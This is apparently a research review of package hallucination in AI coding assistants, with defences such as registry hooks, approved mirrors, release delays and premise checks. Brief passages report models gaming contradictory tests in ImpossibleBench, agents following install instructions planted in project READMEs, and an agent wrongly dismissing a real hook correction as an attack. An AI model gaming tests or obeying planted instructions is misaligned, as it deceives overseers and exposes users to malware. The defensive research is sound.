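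Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of the problem in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested three of OpenAI's GPT models and 13 models with public weights, all from 2023 and 2024. About half of the requests were questions from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Each of the 16 models wrote 19,200 code samples in Python, and 14 of them wrote as many in JavaScript, for a total of 576,000.

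Code alone doesn't always show which packages it needs, because an import statement names a module, and a module's name can differ from its package's name. The researchers therefore collected names from install commands, and also asked each model which packages its code required and which would be useful for the task. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a list of every package on PyPI or npm in January 2024.

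The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of them did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. Spracklen and colleagues treat their rates as minimums, because attackers may have registered some invented names before the researchers compiled their list of real packages.

A count like this can also be too high. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, point out that Python's built-in modules, such as `os` and `math`, come with the language and are not on PyPI, so a simple comparison with the registry counts them as hallucinated packages. In their tests of small open models, this mistake raised the measured hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%. They argue that it also inflated the rates in earlier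 studies, but they measured the effect only on output from the models they tested.

Spracklen and colleagues tested how often invented package names recur by taking 500 requests that had produced one and repeating each request ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Attackers can find the recurring names by questioning the model, and deployers can use the same method to find and block them.

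Most of the invented names (81%) were each produced by only one of the models. Few were simple misspellings, since only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real package's name. Some errors came from confusing languages, as about 9% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

### Retrieval, self-checking and fine-tuning

Spracklen and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the problem on two open models. Each figure is the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

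| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Retrieval | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

The retrieval method searched 65,000 short statements about what popular packages do and added the five most relevant to the request. In the self-checking method, the model checked whether each package name it had given was valid and, if not, tried again up to five times. Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama, which tended to classify nearly every name as valid.

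Fine-tuning means training a model further, here on answers that contained only real packages. It worked best at preventing invented packages, but it made the models worse at programming. CodeLlama's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. DeepSeek's fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss few deployers would accept.

More selective training can avoid much of that loss. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) trained models to make invented package names less likely and real ones more likely, while keeping the rest of their output close to the original. For a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, the share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and the average coding score rose slightly. For a 16-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but the coding score dropped by about 4 points. The test had only 40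 requests, all variants of ones the researchers had chosen because they produced many invented packages. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

Retrieval doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it can make models invent more packages. Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small open models in four programming languages. It cut the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%, but in JavaScript the share rose for seven of the eight models, and the average increased by 12.7 percentage points. A deployer should measure the effect separately for each language its users work in.

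### The 2026 replication

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. These figures come from the fourth version, published in November 2026, which replaces the numbers in earlier versions.

| Model | Invented, share of package mentions | Generations with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
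| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The first two columns of figures differ because one is a share of package mentions and the other is a share of generations. Suppose a model receives 100 requests. It refuses 30, answers 40 without outside packages, and names two packages in each of the other 30 answers. If it invents three of those 60 names, each in a different answer, the rate is 5% of package mentions but 3% of generations.

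Refusals lower the rate by generations because a refused request still counts as a generation but can't contain an invented package. Churilov counts a response as a refusal if the model declined or returned no usable code. GPT-5.4-mini refused so often that it has the highest rate by mentions and the lowest by generations. Excluding its refusals, 3.1% of its responses contain an invented package, compared with 2.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the refusals may have been appropriate, since not every question on Stack Overflow needs code.

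The generation rate is more useful for estimating workload. At these rates, an assistant that gives 1,000 coding answers a day would produce between 22 and 34 with an invented package. The mention rate, between 1 in 28 and 1 in 20, is closer to the risk a user takes when installing a package the assistant has named.

When invented packages are counted by mention, the 2026 models are about level with the commercial models of 2024. The two studies shared requests but collected package names differently, which makes the comparison looser. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The newer models may also have seen the requests in training, which would make their rates look better. DeepSeek V3.2 has public weights, so the gap between leading open and commercial models has closed, although the small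 open models that Djire and colleagues tested still invented packages far more often.

The five models tested could not search a registry during the test, and newer models have since replaced them all. A current coding agent that looks up packages as it works should do better, but Churilov's figures don't measure how much better.

### Why checking the live registries lowered the rates

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper checked package names against lists from 2025. Those lists were out of date by the time of the experiment, so packages published in between counted as invented. For the new version, Churilov looked up every name in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the lookups agreed. Churilov also checked when each package first appeared, so a name registered after the model suggested it still counts as invented.

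The rates fell by about a fifth for every model, but the outdated lists account for only part of the change. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Churilov removed 296 of the 1,394 mentions that earlier versions had counted. Only 51 of the 296 were packages that already existed. Another 189 were correct import statements whose module name differed from the package name, and most of the rest were names that no registry would accept.

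The difference between module and package names causes real errors as well as false counts. A program that uses the Python package `tabula-py` to extract tables from PDF files correctly contains the line `import tabula`. But *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) found that `pip install tabula` installs an unrelated package that formats text tables and was last released in 2012. Churilov's rates exclude mistakes like this because `tabula` exists, so they understate how often a model recommends the wrong package.

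### Python, JavaScript and the names that models share

Every model invented packages more often in Python (4.4% to 6.0% of mentions) than in JavaScript (1.7% to 2.9%). Spracklen and colleagues found the opposite in 2024, with averages of 15.8% for Python and 21.3% for JavaScript. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming gives a model more ways to combine parts of names into something plausible but wrong. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't test it.

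All five models generated the same 104 nonexistent package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. More than half of these differed from a real package's name by one character. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an organisation, so outsiders cannot register them. The registries' rules block some of the others.

An attacker who registered one of the remaining names could reach users of several companies' assistants at once. Asking a second model to confirm that a package exists is also less useful, because both models may have learned the same mistake. Churilov suggests that some of these errors come from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, since several companies train on similar web pages.

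### How often someone registers an invented name

By November 2026, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, or about 1% in six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two more were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the remaining 22. Some may belong to researchers or security firms that reserved the names to keep attackers from using them.

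Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names in April, which allowed a test of whether publicity attracts registrations. People registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, since it could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had once hosted malware, even after the registries had removed the malicious packages.

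Even if people had registered only 1% of the package names that a busy assistant invents, an assistant that invented 30 a day would direct users to a stranger's package about once every three days. Most of those packages may be harmless, but users can't tell which ones from the assistant's answer.

### Looking the name up

As a first check, deployers should look up every package name in the registry before the user sees it or the agent installs it. The lookup takes little time and catches nearly all invented names that nobody has registered. It works best as a hook, a program that the coding agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, because the model can't skip it the way it can ignore an instruction in its prompt.

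*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook that looks up each package when an agent tries to change the file listing a project's packages. The hook blocks the change if a package doesn't exist or its version is out of date. In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent obeyed, but the hook blocked the edit.

The hook also works only if the agent accepts its corrections. In 11 runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treated them as a possible attack, mostly because they named releases newer than its training data. In one of these runs, its reasoning included the claim that version 7 of a tool "doesn't exist", although that version did exist. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the same kind of correction without treating it as suspicious. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the software around the model, which labels such messages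 as coming from a hook and instructs the model to trust them. A deployer that adds its own check should label the messages the same way.

Checking only that a package exists in the registry fails once someone has registered the invented name. Suppose an assistant invents a package on Monday. The check finds no package with that name and blocks the install, which would have been harmless. On Tuesday an attacker publishes malware under the name. On Wednesday the assistant suggests the package to another user, and the check allows the install because the package now exists.

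Schipper tried four names that a research paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed on PyPI. A better lookup would also fetch the package's description, age and publisher, and warn the user if the description doesn't match the task. That should catch `tabula`, but an attacker can write a convincing description.

### Approved lists and private mirrors

A stronger check is to allow only packages that the organisation has already approved. The deployer can enforce this by setting the package manager to install only from a private mirror, an internal server that holds copies of the approved packages. An attempt to install an invented package then fails even if an attacker has registered its name on the public registry.

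The mirror must hold only approved packages, because a complete copy of PyPI would contain the attacker's package. The package manager must also be unable to fall back on the public registry, or it may install a public package whenever the mirror has none with that name.

Spracklen and colleagues call curated package lists blunt and reactive, since somebody has to keep them up to date. The criticism is fair for a public chatbot, whose users might need any of several million packages. A company whose engineers use a few hundred packages can maintain a list more easily, but engineers still need a quick way to request additions, or they will look for ways around the list.

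### Delaying new releases

Deployers that can't restrict installs to an approved list can refuse any release younger than a set age, since malicious releases often disappear quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of the evidence that registries provide about releases, examined 41 malicious releases and found that they had stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40.

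Without a delay, users can download a malicious package even when the registry blocks it quickly. In 2026, PyPI blocked malicious versions of litellm, a popular package for calling language models, about two and a half hours after the upload. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

The main package managers for Python and JavaScript now have a setting to delay installing new releases. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, recommends a delay of one day. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why its update tool, Dependabot, waits three days by default.

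A delay probably protects less against slopsquatting than these figures suggest. The evidence comes largely from attacks on popular packages, which thousands of people download, so someone soon reports the malware. Few people install a package with an invented name, so malware in it could go unnoticed for weeks. A delay also doesn't protect against a name that an attacker registered last year.

A week's delay would also hold back the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using, so AWS recommends a way to override the delay, and Dependabot exempts security updates. The hook from Sharma and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it requires the latest release even if that appeared an hour ago. A deployer that wants both protections could require the newest release that has passed the delay, with an exception for security fixes.

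### Pinning versions

Pinning means recording the exact version of each package a project uses, usually in a file called a lockfile. Later installs fetch the same versions, even if an attacker takes over one of the packages and publishes a malicious update. Many lockfiles also record a fingerprint of each package's contents, so the package manager can detect a changed file.

If an agent adds an attacker's package and pins its version, every later install will fetch the malware, so the deployer should check the name before the agent writes it to the lockfile. Someone also has to update pinned versions as security fixes come out.

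The table compares the four automatic checks. It assumes that the approved list names packages but not particular versions.

| Situation | Lookup | Approved list | Seven-day delay | Lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has registered the invented name | Stops it | Stops it | Install fails anyway | Install fails anyway |
| An attacker registered it yesterday | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
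| An attacker registered it six months ago | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| An attacker published a bad update to an approved package yesterday | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it | Stops it unless someone updates |

### Requiring approval for installs

As a last check, a person approves any package that the project doesn't already use. An agent can reinstall packages from the lockfile without approval, so the reviewer sees only new ones. There should be few enough of these to check properly, which is rarely possible with the code itself.

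The reviewer should compare the package name in the request with the name in the official documentation of the project it supposedly comes from. The assistant's explanation is poor evidence that the package is genuine. A project's public code page is better evidence if it links to the package, though an attacker can also create a convincing page.

Approval should also cover packages the agent finds in a project's own files. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that coding agents refused to install a package recommended in an error message but were less suspicious of instructions in a project's requirements list or README.

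Reviewers make mistakes, so the agent should install new packages and run them for the first time in an isolated environment without passwords or access to live systems. GitHub also advises turning off install scripts where possible. These scripts run code during installation, but the npm packages that Loupia describes ran their code on import, so turning off install scripts wouldn't have stopped them.

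## Programming requests that cannot be met

A nonexistent package name can also come from the user, who may have misremembered it or copied it from another assistant's answer. The request then rests on a false premise, which the answer has to either accept or correct. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 models impossible programming requests, and the models complied more often than they declined. Instructing a model to check the premise first can help a good deal, but it gives the model no information about which packages exist.

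### The requests and the grading

For this benchmark, released in September 2026, the researchers wrote 270 impossible requests by hand. The requests cover six programming languages and 24 subcategories, which form three families:

- Theoretical impossibilities contradict themselves or break a known mathematical result. One asks for an exact count of the distinct values in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory. No program can do this, because it has to remember the values it has seen to know whether the next one is new.
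- Requests for nonexistent software name a plausible package, function, compiler option or version that nobody has released.
- A smaller, mixed family includes misspelled package names, libraries from the wrong language and textbook problems with a twist.

The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls by making the smallest possible change to an impossible request, such as replacing an invented package with a real one. A model that refused every request would fail on these.

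All 17 models have public weights and range from 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each answered all 361 requests once, without tools, for a total of 6,137 responses. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the responses using a note for each request that explained why it was impossible. A response that warned the user and then wrote the code anyway counted as a hallucination.

One of the researchers labelled 138 responses by hand, and the judge agreed with 94% of these labels. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers re-examined every disagreement before settling the human labels. Agreement on how a model had hallucinated was only 67%, so that breakdown is approximate.

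### How the models responded

The models hallucinated in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the other 15%, they gave a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

The models could have refused more often without being too cautious. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 control requests, though they hallucinated on 5% of them.

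In 66% of the hallucinations, the model gave no warning. In 19% it expressed doubt but wrote the code anyway, and in 13% it solved a different problem without saying so. The three models with the lowest hallucination rates expressed doubt in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models learn to notice a suspect request before they learn to act on the suspicion.

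In 47% of the hallucinations, the code installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist, so it would fail before it ran. In another 43%, the code could compile and run, and the only error was a false claim in a comment, a name or the explanation. Such false claims also occurred in answers about nonexistent software, where a model sometimes wrote ordinary working code and gave it the fictional name.

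### The package that 16 models accepted

In one request, a user on a deadline wants to use the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` to load environment variables (settings, often including passwords, that a program reads when it runs) from a file. The package does not exist, but 16 of the 17 models treated it as real.

The answer from DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, began with the command `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`. It then gave a line of code to load the package and call its `config` function at the start of the program. A longer example set three options: `path` for the file's location, `encoding` for its text format and `debug` for extra messages. The answer also included a version for TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and a tip never to commit `.env` files, which hold the program's settings, to version control.

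Much of this is correct for `dotenv`, a popular npm package that does the same job and whose `config` function accepts all three options. The model seems to have attached details of `dotenv` to the invented name, which would explain why the answer is so coherent. The security tip is good advice and probably makes the rest more convincing.

If an attacker had registered the package name, their code would run at startup with access to the passwords in the file. A good answer would have been shorter, telling the user that the package doesn't seem to exist and that `dotenv` does what they need.

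Even MiniMax-M3 made this kind of mistake when asked about `@secure-io/sanitize`, another nonexistent package. It attributed the package to Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check whether it exists.

### Why size helps more with impossible tasks

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but improved less on nonexistent software. Each percentage below is a share of the responses to that kind of request. The last column covers only npm packages and Rust packages (crates).

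| Parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent software | npm packages and crates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

MiniMax-M3 accounts for much of the improvement on nonexistent software. Without it, the largest group's average hallucination rate would be nearly 69%, close to the middle group's, and the rate for npm packages and crates would be about 94%. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on all 22 of those package requests.

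The researchers ran the 12 smaller models in a compressed form, so size isn't the only difference between the smaller and larger models. Two models from the same family, gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, make a cleaner comparison. The larger one hallucinated slightly less on theoretical impossibilities (26% versus 30%) but no less on nonexistent software (80% versus 79%).

A plausible explanation is that textbooks and lecture notes repeatedly explain the famous impossibility results, and each result rules out a whole class of requests. A larger model can learn the result and apply it to a new request. But hardly any text records that a particular package doesn't exist. To reject `dotenv-vault-lite`, a model has to infer that the package would have appeared in its training data if it were real. That inference is weak for a registry with millions of packages, most of them obscure, and it fails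 entirely for a package published after training. A model's answer could still flag the name as unfamiliar, which doesn't require knowledge of the whole registry.

### Wording and spelling

Each request used one of ten phrasings. The hallucination rate was 64% when the user wanted an example for internal documentation and 63% when the task was part of modernising a service. It was 44% for a "quick question" and 43% when the user was learning the language. The rates for requests that mentioned a deadline or a tech lead's wishes were in between, at 52% and 56%, so social pressure doesn't seem to be the main cause.

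The 21-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. Each request appeared in only one phrasing, so some of the gap may come from the requests themselves, although the order stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for subcategory. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Dubois and colleagues that models become more sycophantic (inclined to agree with the user) as the wording moves from a question to a statement to a firm conviction.

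Accuracy also depends on whether a request asks about a fact directly or assumes it. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) reports that the model Llama-2-13b correctly answered all 4,004 direct factual questions in a test, presumably because the researchers had chosen facts it could recall. When the questions assumed false versions of the same facts, accuracy fell to 24.3%. The model is old, but the result suggests that asking whether a package exists may work better than asking how to use it.

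The models hallucinated on 14% of requests that misspelled a real package's name, but on 94% of those that named a nonexistent npm package. A misspelling resembles one well-known name, so the model has an obvious correction to make, whereas an invented name such as `express-fastrouter` looks plausible.

Differences between requests explained more of the variation in outcomes (34%) than differences between models did (15%).

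### Closed models

These rates come from deliberately difficult requests, so they don't measure how often a coding assistant hallucinates in ordinary use. The benchmark also left out closed models, whose weights are not public, and tools that could have looked up a name.

Some closed models do much better on a related test. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, reports results for BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsense questions built from real terms in software and four other fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected only 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, which may have helped it. These questions are also more like requests for something theoretically impossible than requests that name an invented package. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented about 4% of the packages it named in Churilov's experiment,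 so it might well accept `dotenv-vault-lite`.

The summary *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time on Anthropic's own test, which isn't specific to software. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected them 76% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 57%.

Evidence on newer coding agents is less direct. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks in real codebases. Ten of the tasks contain a false premise that the agent should refute. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest pass rate, 52.2%, but the leaderboard gives only one figure per model for all 60 tasks, so it doesn't show how any agent handled those ten.

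### Telling the model to check the premise

Several experiments have tested the simple remedy of telling the model to look for errors in the request before answering. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) planted faults in short coding problems by deleting a detail or adding a misleading hint. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) did much the same with maths problems. *FreshLLMs* (2023) used factual questions and supplied the models with search results.

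| Test | Model | Faults caught without the instruction | Faults caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | GPT-4.1 | 23% | 81% |
| Coding problems | o4-mini | 12% | 71% |
| Maths problems | GPT-4.1 | 28% | 73% |
| Maths problems | o4-mini | 4% | 74% |
| Factual questions | GPT-4 | 71% | 77% |
| Factual questions | GPT-3.5 | 36% | 60% |

The gains on coding and maths problems are large, but neither of those tests gave the instruction with sound problems, so they can't show how often it causes false alarms. *FreshLLMs* tested the instruction on questions with valid premises, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 27.1%, while GPT-4's fell only from 77.1% to 74.2%. The instruction also lengthens answers. GPT-4.1's were nearly twice as long on the faulty coding problems as on the original ones.

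The wording of the instruction matters. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested an instruction telling models not to let the user's premise influence their answer. The instruction was unreliable, and it made some models more likely to go along with the user. However, the test used yes-or-no questions about contested issues, where there may be no factual error to find.

A longer instruction can describe when the model shouldn't answer. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), such instructions made models abstain more often when they should, without many more needless abstentions. But reasoning models in the same study often expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, much like the models that warned Dasu's team about a package and then wrote code for it.

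Giving a model permission to stop may matter as much as instructing it to check. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written requirements, so a model could pass only by breaking the requirements. On small tasks, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any flawed test cut the share of tasks it passed this way from 92% to 1%. On tasks in larger codebases, a similar instruction cut the share only from 66% to 54%. When the model could also end the task by flagging it for a person, the share fell to 9%. This option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

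### What a deployer can do

None of these instruction tests used invented packages, so a deployer has to adapt the wording and try it out. A reasonable starting point for the system prompt would be:

> Before writing code, check that the packages, functions, options and versions named in the request exist, and that its requirements don't conflict. If you don't recognise a name or can't meet a requirement, stop and tell the user which one. Suggest a real alternative if you know of one.

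The deployer should test the instruction on pairs of requests, one sound and one with an invented name or an impossible requirement, and count false alarms as well as catches. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests contain a false premise, and the instruction raises the share caught from 23% to 81%. The assistant would catch about 16 of the 20 instead of about 5. If it also wrongly questioned 3% of the 980 sound requests, it would interrupt about 29 users who had made no mistake.

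Deployers need to take particular care with a product that turns tickets into prompts, because tickets usually present the work as already agreed. They could first ask the model, in a separate call, whether the task is possible and whether the software the ticket names exists.

Registry lookups should cover the names in the user's request as well as those the model adds. The product can look up the names in the request before calling the model and include the results in the input.

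The software around the model can also hold back code when the answer expresses doubt that a package exists or that the task is possible. Even if this worked perfectly, it would have stopped only the 19% of hallucinations in which the models expressed doubt. Dasu and colleagues also suggest treating a reasoning model that runs out of output space as a sign that the task may be impossible. Their figures offer little support for this, since MiniMax-M3 ran out of space on 7% of the impossible requests and 9% of the solvable ones.

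To catch code that runs but doesn't do what the answer claims, a tester has to check the claim itself. For the program that supposedly counts distinct values in fixed memory, a tester could measure its memory use on a thousand distinct values and then on a million. If memory use grows, the claim is false. A few test runs can't show that a program is secure against every attack, so someone who knows the field has to judge that claim.

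## Library functions that do not exist

A registry lookup confirms that a package exists, but code can still call a function the package doesn't have. Deployers can prevent some of these calls by giving the model the right documentation, and they can catch many of the rest by analysing, compiling or running the code. Misuse of a real function is harder to catch, and programmers report it about as often as they report invented functions.

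### From a wrong call to an error message

A library's application programming interface (API) is the set of functions, classes and parameters that other programs can use, along with the types of value they accept and return.

scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, has a class named `CountVectorizer` that counts the words in a set of texts. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give this example of a call with an invented parameter:

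`CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')`

The class is real, and so is `stop_words`, which makes it skip common words such as "the". But `CountVectorizer` has no parameter named `punctuation_pattern`, so when Python reaches this line, it stops with a message like this:

`TypeError: CountVectorizer.__init__() got an unexpected keyword argument 'punctuation_pattern'`

Here `__init__` is the function that sets up a new object, and a keyword argument is a value that the caller passes by name. The repair is easy because the message includes the invented name. The class's real parameter, `token_pattern`, defines what counts as a word, and its default already ignores punctuation, so the programmer can delete the invented parameter.

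Python reports that a function doesn't exist only when it runs the line that uses it. If that line is in code that handles a rare kind of file, months may pass before anyone sees the error.

### Why models invent parts of real libraries

Most libraries name things consistently, so a model that follows the usual pattern is often right even about functions it has rarely seen. Following the pattern also produces plausible names that don't exist, such as `punctuation_pattern` for a class that has a `token_pattern`.

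Models have to guess more often about rarely used functions, for the same reason Kalai and colleagues give for obscure facts. They also make mistakes about functions that have changed. Older TensorFlow programs call `tf.Session()` to run a calculation, but TensorFlow 2 no longer has a function under that name, so the call fails with an attribute error. Miranda-Pena and colleagues count such a call as an invented feature, although the model probably learned it from code that once worked.

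*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such changes on 13 models, using 29 releases of the Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Depending on the library, between 33% and 71% of functions had appeared, disappeared or changed their parameters over those releases. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same and 86.1 on those that had changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3 and 82.4. The gap was widest for the newest releases. Reasoning raised the scores of the three models that the researchers retested, but the gap still widened with newer releases.

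Telling a model which library release the project used did not measurably improve accuracy, but describing what the required function does, without naming it, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding a line such as "this project uses PyTorch 2.1" to the prompt is therefore unlikely to help much on its own. Training data mixes code written for many releases, and a model cannot reliably match functions to releases.

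Cipollone and colleagues also separated invented functions from real functions other than the one the task required. The table covers functions that had changed between releases, and the prompt included the release number and a description. A few answers fit none of the columns.

| Library | Model | Required function | Different real function | Function in no tracked release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
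| PyTorch | GPT-4.1 | 62.9% | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| PyTorch | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| PyTorch | GPT-5.5 | 90.4% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| NumPy | GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 15.8% | 6.2% |
| NumPy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.8% | 13.1% | 5.1% |
| NumPy | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

On NumPy, GPT-5.5 invented almost no functions, but it chose a real function other than the expected one nearly as often as GPT-4.1 did. Some of those choices may have been acceptable, because the benchmark accepts only the function that the original programmer called.

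*AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) collected mistakes that programmers had blamed on AI, from code changes on GitHub, shared ChatGPT conversations and 20 interviews. It found 68 cases of functions or attributes that didn't exist. In another 68 cases the function was real, but it was unsuitable (36) or had the wrong parameters (32). These counts include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A nonexistent function usually produces an error message, while an unsuitable one often doesn't, so unsuitable functions are probably more common than the counts suggest.

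### Supplying the documentation

A deployer can have software find the relevant documentation and add it to the model's input before the model writes any code. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a benchmark called CloudAPIBench. The models are out of date, but the experiment still shows when documentation helps and when it does harm.

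The benchmark has 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from the cloud services of Amazon or Microsoft. Each task contains the necessary setup and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the function call. The researchers classed a function as rare if it appeared up to 10 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and as common if it appeared more than 100 times.

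To score the model's call, the researchers built a dummy function with the same parameters as the real one and tested whether the call fitted it. This catches invented names and missing arguments, but not arguments with the wrong value.

In the main experiment, the model first drafted a call, and a search program used the draft to find a page of documentation. The researchers set the search to return the right page only half the time. The table gives the share of GPT-4o's calls that were valid.

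| Method | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Documentation every time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

GPT-4o solved 90% of HumanEval's general programming problems, so its trouble with rare functions wasn't due to a lack of programming skill. Giving it documentation raised its score on rare functions by 9 points but lowered its score on common ones by 39. This is probably because a wrong page distracted the model from common functions it would have remembered correctly, and did less harm with rare functions because the model was less likely to remember those correctly anyway.

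The researchers examined this more closely with StarCoder2-3B, a small open model. Documentation harmed the model's calls to common functions unless the search found the right page more than 80% of the time. When the search always found the right page, a list of the function's parameters raised the share of valid calls from 42% to 87%. The full page raised it to 89% but took 685 tokens on average, compared with 53 for the list. A plain description of the function raised it to only 53%. A deployer with limited room in the prompt should therefore supply the parameter list first.

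The last row of the table comes from a method that fetches documentation more selectively. Software looks up the name of the drafted function in an index of real ones and finds the lowest probability that the model gave to any token in the name. It fetches documentation only if the name is missing from the index or that probability is below 0.8. For GPT-4o, it fetched documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

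Most products call common functions far more often than this benchmark does. If 90% of an assistant's calls were to common functions and 10% to rare ones, GPT-4o's figures would give 88% valid calls without documentation, 54% with documentation every time and 90% with the selective method. The selective method would add two points over using no documentation, but it would help most with rare functions, which users are least able to check from memory.

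Checking the index and token probabilities still misses a real but unsuitable function that the model chose confidently, because the name is in the index and has a high probability. Some commercial models don't give deployers token probabilities, so those deployers can check only the index. A current model is probably better than GPT-4o at ignoring an irrelevant page, but a deployer should test this on both common and rare functions before adding documentation to every request.

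In experiments by Ashik and colleagues, code often failed to run even when the model had the full documentation. The hardest cases were functions that had changed, often in just one parameter. With documentation, 58% of the code for these functions ran, compared with about 77% when the task was to replace an outdated function with another. When the change is that small, the model may still call the function the old way.

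The overall share of programs that ran rose from 66% to about 74% when the models were asked to reason about the documentation and then check their own code. For example, they were told to confirm that the replacement function had all its required parameters and that the code contained no invented arguments. Most of the gain came from the checking. Of the programs that still failed, 27% had wrong parameters and 16% relied on a false assumption about the function's behavior, such as the type of value it returned. A newer model would probably make fewer of these errors.

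Coding agents can search documentation themselves, but as Cipollone and colleagues point out, nothing prompts a model to look up a change it has no information about. It seems safer for the deployer's software to read the version numbers from the project's dependency file and fetch the matching documentation whenever the code calls a function that has changed.

### Static analysis after generation

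Static analysis checks code without running it, which makes it fast and safe. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested how many invented library features it can find. They used three sets of Python problems that come with tests: DS-1000 (7 data-science libraries), Odex (79 libraries) and BigCodeBench (139 libraries). Six models wrote the code: Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B.

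The researchers ran each program and counted it as containing an invented feature if it failed with an attribute, import, type or missing-module error. They report invented features in 8.1% to 40% of responses, but this range is approximate, since their detailed results for the three small models include rates as low as 5.4%.

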